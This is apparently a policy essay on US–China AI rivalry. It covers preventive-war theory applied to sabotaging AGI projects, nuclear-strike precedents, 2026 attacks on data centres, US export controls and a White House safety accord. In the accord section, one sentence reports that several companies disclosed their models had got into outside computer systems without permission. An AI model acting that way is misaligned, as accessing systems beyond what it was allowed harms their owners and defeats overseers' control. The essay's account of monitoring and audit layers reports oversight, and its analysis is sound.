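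CNAS recommends that officials rehearse the decision to act against a Chinese AGI project, including the timing and the means. This falls well short of recommending an attack, although headlines made the proposal sound more aggressive. CNAS also urges Washington to raise AGI in talks with Beijing and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. Stokes does not think AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If that is right, either country would have much less reason to strike.

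The report is still evidence for MAIM, because it shows a former American official planning for a Chinese lead in roughly the way Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Someone in Beijing has very likely done the same for an American lead. But the report comes from a think tank, and a government that plans for a strike may never order one.

The report quickly reached Chinese readers. On 4 September the military section of China.com, a Chinese news portal, described it as smelling strongly of gunpowder, under a headline that called the idea extremely reckless. That phrase apparently came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who objected to attacking data centres over uses that might never come about. American planners would face the same difficulty as Chinese ones, because they would need to track progress towards AGI before they could know what to bomb. CNAS recommends, among other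 things, that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to do this.

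## Does a wider lead make a preventive attack more likely?

A wider American lead makes a sprint more likely to succeed, which gives China more reason to attack. But a country with more chips can also spread them over more sites, which makes an attack less likely to work. Political scientists' theory of preventive war helps weigh these effects, and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes provides a rough test of that theory.

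### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

War destroys lives and property on both sides, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that gives each about what it could expect to win by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may fail to reach a settlement when one of them is growing stronger. The rising state could promise not to demand more later, but nobody can enforce that promise, and the state will have good reason to break it once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a chance of winning.

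Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, and both value each year at 90% of the one before, which makes the whole future worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and a war would cost it 1. Fighting now is worth 4 to it (half of 10, minus 1). If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year a war would be worth nothing to the declining state (a tenth of 10, minus 1), so the rising state could take everything. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

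δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives next year compared with this year. In the example the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

Fearon argues that a declining state can have a reason to attack preventively even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Iraq was never going to invade the United States after it took Kuwait in 1990, but it might have gained a great deal of bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. An American promise never to attack China would not address this fear, because a United States with superintelligence might get its way over trade or Taiwan without using force.

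*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to AI. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses trade and allies, which restrains it a little. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be free of that restraint, and the essay puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain such an advantage above 50%. It suggests that AI might make lie detection reliable, so that leaders could prove they meant to keep their promises. But Fearon's problem arises even when both governments understand each other's motives perfectly. A president who sincerely promises restraint could still have good reason to break the promise five years later, or could have left office by then.

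Fearon also warns against expecting too much from the theory. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use its new strength in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that other disputes were also needed to cause it.

### Visible chips and hidden decisions

In Fearon's example, power shifts without either side choosing it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the government from investing, and peace prevails. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. The American invasion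 of Iraq in 2003, over weapons that Iraq did not have, fits this description.

China can see much of the American compute lead, but most of that lead comes from companies that buy chips to serve customers, and a Chinese threat would not stop Google from building data centres. A threat might deter a president from ordering a sprint, but the sprint might only involve giving those chips different work, which satellites cannot see. China would therefore struggle both to deter the buildup and to detect a sprint, which makes war more likely.

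### When an attack is worth its cost

China would attack an American sprint if

*q* × *s* × *V* > *K*

Here *q* is the chance that the sprint would bring dominance, *s* is the chance that sabotage would stop the sprint, *V* is what China would lose if dominated, and *K* is the downside of attacking, including the risk of war. The numbers below, including *V* = 100 and *K* = 13, are invented.

| Situation | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* × *V* | What China does |
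|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Attacks |
| Wider lead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | Attacks |
| Wider lead, with dispersed and hardened data centres | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | Holds back |
| Moderate lead, with dispersed and hardened data centres | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | Holds back |

If *K* and *V* stay the same, a wider lead increases the danger unless *s* falls by a larger factor than *q* rises. In the third row, *q* has doubled but *s* has fallen by a factor of 2.5, so their product is lower than in the first row. Adding chips does not automatically lower *s*. A company could put twice as many chips in the same few giant campuses, which would raise *q* and leave *s* unchanged.

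The order also matters. If the United States widens its lead first and protects its data centres afterwards, the product rises from 15 to 30 before falling to 12. If it protects them first, the product falls from 15 to 6 and then rises only to 12.

Arnold pointed out in AI Frontiers that a government that sees worrying signs can also wait for better information. In the wider-lead case, an immediate attack is worth 17 to China (30 − 13). Suppose that by waiting a few months China could learn for certain whether the sprint would succeed, and could still attack in time. It would then attack only in the 60% of cases where the sprint would succeed, each worth 37 (50 − 13), so waiting would be worth about 22 and would be the better choice. But if the United States hardened its data centres during those months and *s* fell to 0.2, waiting would be worth only about 4, and China would do better to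 attack at once.

Arnold describes a further spiral, in which each side expects the other to strike and so tries to strike first. Fearon doubts that this spiral often starts wars by itself. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first.

The result is very sensitive to *V*. If Chinese leaders thought domination ten times as bad, a *V* of 1,000, an attack with a 2% chance of preventing it would be worth 20, which is more than *K*. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the calculation volatile for a similar reason, that both the stakes and the uncertainty are immense. However, a nuclear war might be as bad for China as domination, so *K* would also be much higher for any method that seriously risked one. Quiet sabotage would therefore look worthwhile at a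 much lower *V* than a missile strike would.

### Fewer chips, less to lose

The size of the lead also affects *K*. If the United States answered sabotage by disabling Chinese data centres, China would lose little if it had few chips. At 8 to 1, destroying every AI chip that Chinese firms have would eliminate only an eighth as much compute as the United States has at risk. China's breakout time is also longer, so losing its chips would hardly change its chances of reaching superintelligence first.

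A wider American lead makes mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, less mutual. Both countries would give up a sprint to superintelligence that the United States might complete but China cannot yet attempt. American officials would get little in return for their restraint, because the lead already protects them from a sudden Chinese sprint.

But losing chips can do more harm when they are scarce. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres that housed the supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that these machines ran on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. An American company that lost a data centre could order new chips from Nvidia, while export controls would make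 that much harder for a Chinese company. Retaliation in kind might therefore do lasting damage to the use of AI in China's economy, even if it had little effect on the race.

The United States could also respond in other ways, such as sanctions or an attack on Chinese military networks. Having fewer chips gives China less to lose mainly if the two countries only sabotage each other's AI projects quietly. In any larger conflict, the danger of war would matter far more than the number of chips on either side.

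### Why a distant follower might bargain

A country so far behind that an attack would probably fail may prefer to negotiate, getting what terms it can before the leader becomes too strong to need its agreement. The leader also has a reason to offer terms, since it does not want to be attacked while it is still vulnerable. Amodei's original plan for a coalition of democracies relied on the coalition's last remaining adversaries making a similar choice.

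The problem, again, is that the leader could break the deal. Fearon sees a partial solution when one state can transfer sources of military power to another. When European governments expanded their territory, they used to let rivals take some in compensation, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. The modern equivalent would be to let China have more chips. Owning chips would reassure China more than renting them, because Washington could cut off rented ones. In the invented example, with *s* at 0.5, China would not attack once *q* fell below 0.26.

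Narrowing the lead is close to the opposite of what export controls are for. It would leave the United States less time to work on safety, and it could make a Chinese sprint possible. A leader can also limit itself without helping its rival. North Korea accepted limits on itself in 1994, when William Perry, then the US defense secretary, and other officials were prepared to risk war over its nuclear programme. It agreed to restrictions in return for power reactors and other benefits, but the deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Such a bargain can postpone an attack even when neither side trusts the other, but it lasts only while both gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

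### What states did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments fearing what a rival was about to build. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked nuclear programmes or considered doing so between 1941 and 2000. A later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann), counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Nearly all took place during wars already under way. As of 2012, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), only two were peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

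Governments planned attacks on nuclear programmes far more readily than they carried them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967. The Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa's programme in the 1970s and asked for American help, but did not get it. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute.

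The United States came close to attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to infiltrate the mainland. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the following month. Fuhrmann thinks the military drawbacks of an attack were part of the reason. The wide American lead probably also encouraged patience, since a few Chinese bombs would not have overturned the nuclear balance. This case is weak evidence of how a country that was behind would behave.

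Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the attack did not end Iraq's nuclear programme. France refused to help the programme afterwards, which slowed it. However, the political scientist Dan Reiter disputes that the raid was a success, according to the blog Duck of Minerva, and an article from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that such attacks can drive a programme into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security. The reactor was officially civilian and under international safeguards, but this did not reassure Israel, so American AI companies should not assume that inspections alone would reassure China.

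Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, is closer to what China might do to a training run. It made the centrifuges spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The worm destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Both *K* and *s* in the condition were low.

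In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an open attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, possibly including secret ones, and had never fought a direct war with Israel. Israel and the United States attacked anyway in June 2025 (BESA Center, *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, 2025). By then Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other, and Iran's allies were much weaker. Eight months later the United States and Israel struck Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

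The Iranian case suggests that dispersal alone will not keep an attacker away, and so does the statistical evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states mostly attacked or considered attacking when they felt highly threatened, above all by an authoritarian state they had fought before. Fuhrmann notes that many of the factors related to an attack's likely success and cost were statistically insignificant. That suggests *V* matters more than *s* or *K*, at least in determining which programmes governments consider bombing. Still, officials do cite the likely backlash as a reason for holding back. India feared international condemnation, and President George W. Bush, who refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor, wrote that the mission would be easy but the blowback severe.

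### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In most of these cases, a stronger state threatened a weaker one that did not yet have the bomb. China would be attacking the leader, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. Governments have considered peacetime attacks on the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but none of them carried one out. The closest precedent for an attack by a follower is probably the Allied campaign against a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, because the Allies feared that Germany was ahead in the race for the bomb. They sent commandos, dropped hundreds of bombs and finally sank a ferry carrying equipment to Germany. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, which turned out to be far from building a bomb.

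A data centre is also a worse target than a reactor. Israel could set back Iraq and Syria by destroying one building in each country, whereas American labs have many sites, and copies of a model's weights can survive the loss of any of them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that the warning signs are less clear for AI too. The signs of a nuclear programme were uranium enrichment, plutonium production and finally a test explosion, yet intelligence agencies still missed whole facilities in Iraq before 1991.

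The greatest difference from the nuclear cases may be what the attacker is trying to prevent. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful at blackmail than other states. Governments that feared domination by a new nuclear power were often mistaken. Chinese leaders might be just as mistaken about superintelligence, but they would act on what they believed. If superintelligence did bring a decisive advantage, the nuclear record would understate the temptation to attack.

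### Data centres as targets in 2026

States have now bombed data centres in two wars. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. An Iranian news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

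*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, doubts that Iran knew whether the sites handled any military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to harm America's Gulf allies, send a message to those who supported the American military, and disrupt daily life. None of these is a preventive motive. Still, the strikes did lasting damage. In September Amazon said it could not restore the data at two of the sites, although most customers had been able to move elsewhere.

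Ukraine's campaign in October came closer to an attack on a country's AI. Between 8 and 11 October its drones hit three Yandex data centres, including one that housed two of the company's three supercomputers. They then hit an AI centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte. Most experts expect repairs to take months or years, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three in four days.

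Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and Russia was already years behind in AI, so nobody was trying to prevent Russian dominance. These attacks are better evidence about *s* and *K*, because they show that a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can put a data centre out of action for a long time, and they suggest that governments at war no longer regard such buildings as off limits. The attacks are weak evidence that China would attack a nuclear power across the Pacific in peacetime.

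### Taiwan's chip factories

China could also target TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most American-designed AI chips. The growth of the American compute lead depends on these factories, and they are about 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast. A blockade could stop them without a strike, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and the factories would eventually lose power. Even undamaged factories would struggle to keep working without foreign parts, materials and engineers.

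Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would not remove the chips American companies already have. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 80 units of compute and adds 80 a year, nine tenths of them from Taiwan, while China has 10 and adds 10 a year, half of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's production continues, the American lead is still 8 to 1 after a year (160 to 20). If it stops, the lead falls to about 6 to 1 (88 to 15). An American lab that was months from superintelligence could finish with the chips it had, but a sprint that needed several more years of growth would be at serious risk of failing. Taiwan is therefore a target if China acts early, but once a lab is close to finishing, China would have to attack the data centres instead.

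People in Taiwan sometimes call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because China needs the chips and so has a reason not to put the factories at risk. Export controls weaken that shield, because the fewer advanced Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose if the factories stopped. The United States would lose as much as before. The same asymmetry exists with data centres, but it may matter more here, because stopping chip production would hurt the American lead more than anything else China could do without attacking American soil.

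The United States can reduce the danger by making more chips at home, and TSMC already produces some in Arizona. But new factories take years to build and, as with hardened data centres, China might see its leverage shrinking and decide to use it before it is gone.

A war over Taiwan would do China enormous damage, and Beijing seems unlikely to start one only to slow down American AI. But China has wanted control of Taiwan for decades for other reasons, and fear of an American superintelligence might persuade leaders who were already close to choosing war, much as fear of Russia's growth did in Berlin in 1914. Once such a war had begun, attacking American data centres would bring China far less additional harm than it would in peacetime. Most attacks on nuclear facilities happened in wars that had started over something else, as did every strike on a data centre in 2026.

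## How do export controls enter the reasoning of US officials and companies?

Chinese leaders deciding whether to act against an American sprint would want to know what the United States plans to do with its compute lead. The reasons US officials give for export controls are some of the best public evidence of those plans. Since 2022, those reasons have been mostly military. Officials who speak of AI "dominance" usually mean that the world should use American technology. The idea that chips could give the United States a lasting advantage over every rival comes mainly from AI companies, particularly Anthropic.

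### "As large of a lead as possible"

The United States used to let rivals have technology a couple of generations behind its own. As American chips improved, officials could allow exports of older ones and keep about the same lead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected this "sliding scale" for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

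That aim has no upper limit, so it could justify almost any control. But Sullivan was talking about chips, and AI was one item on a list of priorities that also included quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and ChatGPT was not released until two months later. He compared the $52 billion in the new CHIPS Act with the cost of the Manhattan Project, but that money was for chip factories and research.

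Sullivan's example of successful controls was Russia. He said that allied restrictions had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that this showed controls could weaken an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent it from gaining new technology. He wanted a military and economic lead, and didn't describe a point at which it would become decisive.

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule that the present system is based on. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a client alert from the law firm Thompson Hine, quotes the agency's aim of limiting China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal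 Register, 2022), gives China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as the grounds. It also cites "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. That policy helps explain why BIS restricted sales to the whole country, since the army might end up using a chip sold to a Chinese internet company.

The rule put Sullivan's aim into practice by requiring a licence for chips that exceeded fixed limits on processing speed and on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Because the limits did not rise as American chips improved, the gap between what Americans and Chinese firms could buy would grow every year. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections, and BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover it.

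BIS justified the rule by citing weapons and supercomputers, but the rule also kept the best chips from every Chinese company that wanted to train a chatbot. An official who wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general would have written much the same rule, so readers cannot tell from its text which motive mattered more. Sullivan's speech makes the broader motive plausible.

AI itself had become the main concern by January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, an alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give countries and companies that accepted its security conditions access to the best American models and large clusters of chips. This plan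 for controlling who could have powerful AI is closer to Amodei's coalition than to a sprint. Allies objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before enforcing it.

### What the AI Action Plan means by dominance

The Trump administration uses stronger language, writing on its page for *America's AI Action Plan* that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the plan treats this dominance as a foundation of national security.

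The plan explains the word in mostly commercial terms. In passages reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" wins because it will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the goal in similar terms, as quoted in National Law Review's *White House Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*. He called winning the race non-negotiable and wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". A country in that position would have a great deal of influence, like a company whose software everyone has to use, but it could not disarm China.

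The plan also compares AI to the space race. The United States won that race by landing on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for another two decades.

Most of the plan's recommendations fit the commercial meaning. It recommends removing regulations, building power stations and data centres, and getting slow-moving industries such as healthcare to adopt AI. It calls for start-ups and universities to have better access to compute, which would spread out chips that a sprint would concentrate. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Chinese labs. A government that hoped to reach superintelligence well before China would have good reason to discourage such releases.

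The plan's sections on China are tougher. A summary by another law firm, Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes plans to expand export controls, deny "foreign adversaries" American compute, and stop China from using American technology to close the gap in AI. The plan also tells intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. A government preparing to sprint to superintelligence would want both the export controls and the intelligence, but so would one that only wanted to protect its industry and avoid surprises.

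Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, sees a conflict between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, because allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Talk of dominance presumably sounds worse to Chinese officials, since the United States has not offered China a partnership.

### Selling China the H200

If dominance means market share, selling chips to China can look like a way to win. In July 2025, the month the Action Plan came out, Nvidia said the government would let it resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much better chip, if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

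On 15 January 2026, BIS adopted a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, under which officials consider each licence application for the H200 or similar chips separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity of that chip that American customers have received.

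BIS justified the H200 sales to China by citing the need to keep American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leadership in AI. It said the conditions on the sales were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which is a much lower standard than Sullivan's. An American lead of 2 to 1 would satisfy a literal reading of that standard, while someone who wanted the largest possible lead would sell China no H200s at all. The sales affect the lead less than the cap suggests, because American companies can also buy newer chips that remain off limits to China.

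The rule also treated Chinese companies differently depending on where they wanted the chips. BIS would review applications to send H200s to an Alibaba data centre in China case by case, but it would still presume that it should refuse applications for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China anywhere in the world. But Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia from non-Chinese operators, and many did.

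### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of this freedom to rent. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

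Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because BIS thinks they are too likely to end up in China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

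The rule's stated purpose is to keep "certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power" that relies on American technology to harm US security and foreign policy. BIS expects the restrictions to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced AI models. It warns that such models could help with "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", as well as cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The rule's summary doesn't mention an American lead or dominance.

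Chinese companies may still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, because BIS does not consider them the same threat. This exemption shows that BIS is trying to limit China's ability to train and run advanced models, not to damage its internet economy. A government that wanted a larger capability lead would also target that ability.

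Members of Congress openly mention protecting the American lead in AI, which BIS leaves out. In House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says the rule will "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The Wall Street Journal reported that the loophole had supplied up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power and that American companies might now take over the chips, according to Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). If China lost a quarter of its compute, an American lead of 8 to 1 would become nearly 11 to 1.

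In a press release, BIS (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. There was an immediate political reason for the rule, though the National Security Council's involvement might also suggest a grand strategy.

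Earlier in November, leaks exposed Jensen Huang's ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, further reports said the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed sanctions on Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to act. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board but has since returned to the company. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

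Officials had been considering a rule for some time, however. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing the rule and that it could help answer the critics. The scandal therefore explains the rule's timing better than its content, and probably also explains why the Treasury took over the work from an agency the scandal had embarrassed.

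A week before the remote access rule came out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension of another restriction, the Affiliates Rule, which would apply existing restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The remote access rule also leaves room for a deal, because officials will consider licences case by case. They could refuse nearly all of them or, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario, let Chinese companies rent from the large American cloud companies.

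| Date | Measure | Chinese access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that cover the A800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | No change, because nobody enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser |
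| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter, for about six weeks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Tighter |

The Biden administration consistently tightened export controls, but the Trump administration has changed direction repeatedly. It has cited American leadership in AI as a reason both to sell chips and to withhold them. A government working towards superintelligence on a fixed schedule probably would not behave this way.

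### What a sprint would involve

Neither the rhetoric about dominance nor the export control policy is a plan to build superintelligence. Such a plan would need an organisation in charge, a budget, a deadline and a great many chips. A government that took the risk of theft seriously would also keep much of the work secret.

| Sign of a sprint | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pooled compute | The leading labs keep their chips separate and compete for customers |
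| Public money | Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development |
| Secrecy | The labs withhold some models and research, but sell access to many of their best models |
| A central project | The Genesis Mission is a central project, but for science |
| Denying chips to rivals | Washington restricts most advanced chips but has opened the way to H200 sales |

The Genesis Mission comes closest to a US sprint to superintelligence. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the order compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where AI models and agents would speed up research in fields such as fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are among the companies that agreed to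 take part.

This is a central government project with public computers, but its purpose is to use AI for science. The order does not set superintelligence as a goal. The project is also small by AI industry standards. Solstice, the largest AI supercomputer the Department of Energy announced in 2025, was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, less than 2% of the roughly 6 million Nvidia is expected to make in 2026.

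If the US government later decided to sprint, it could build on the Genesis Mission, which gives officials working relationships with the labs and secure places to do research. But it would have to get most of the chips it needed from companies, and no public measure requires them to hand any over.

A secret project could exist without leaving any of these signs. The US government would find it hard to hide the purchase of several hundred thousand chips, but it could pay a company to do secret work in that company's ordinary data centres. The public record therefore shows only that the government has not openly organised a sprint.

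### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump had a good opportunity to take charge of the labs when he brought their leaders to the White House in September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after several of them had disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

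1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment, including the danger that it might hack other systems or help someone make weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

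As Mascellino describes them, the terms place no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. A company could satisfy all four layers and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed, provided it fixed the problems it found. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

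The accord doesn't call for faster development either. A president who wanted a sprint might have asked the six companies to share chips or researchers, or set them a common goal, but Trump let them choose their own pace. Basu writes that Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. His policy is to let the companies race and to take credit for the result, which requires far less of the government than a sprint would.

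### Amodei on chips and a unipolar world

Some companies have thought much harder than the government about what a lead in chips might eventually bring about. Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at a low price. Many people took the release as proof that the controls had failed, but Amodei argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what one would expect, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly every year. Companies then spend the savings on training better models, so cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips.

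He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. From this he derived two possible worlds:

- If China can get millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with very powerful AI in both countries. Amodei feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and could pull ahead.
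- If China cannot get them, the world will be unipolar, at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies will have such models. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls would largely decide whether the world became unipolar or bipolar. This is the clearest statement by anyone in the industry of how chip controls could lead to something like a decisive strategic advantage, and it goes well beyond anything in the export rules. But he was unsure how long a unipolar world would last, and wrote that he wanted to keep China from military dominance, not from the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

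The first step of the argument has not worked out as he hoped. Estimates from Somala and Bye, ServerNews and SemiAnalysis add up to the equivalent of nearly 3 million H100s, counting Huawei's 2026 production, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and smuggled chips. By that rough count, China already has millions of chips, though no single lab controls them all. The November rule could reduce the number considerably, but it came nearly two years after the essay. Theft of the leading model's weights would also end a unipolar world, although the United States could still run far more copies of the model.

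Anthropic also had money at stake in January 2025. If DeepSeek had matched the best models for a few million dollars, investors had less reason to give Anthropic billions. In his essay, Amodei defended both the controls and his company's expensive approach by arguing that having more chips still leads to better models.

### Chhabra's testimony

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had worked on technology policy under Sullivan at the National Security Council. In December 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Sullivan had used those words about chips, but Chhabra applied them to AI and to all the science and manufacturing it might transform.

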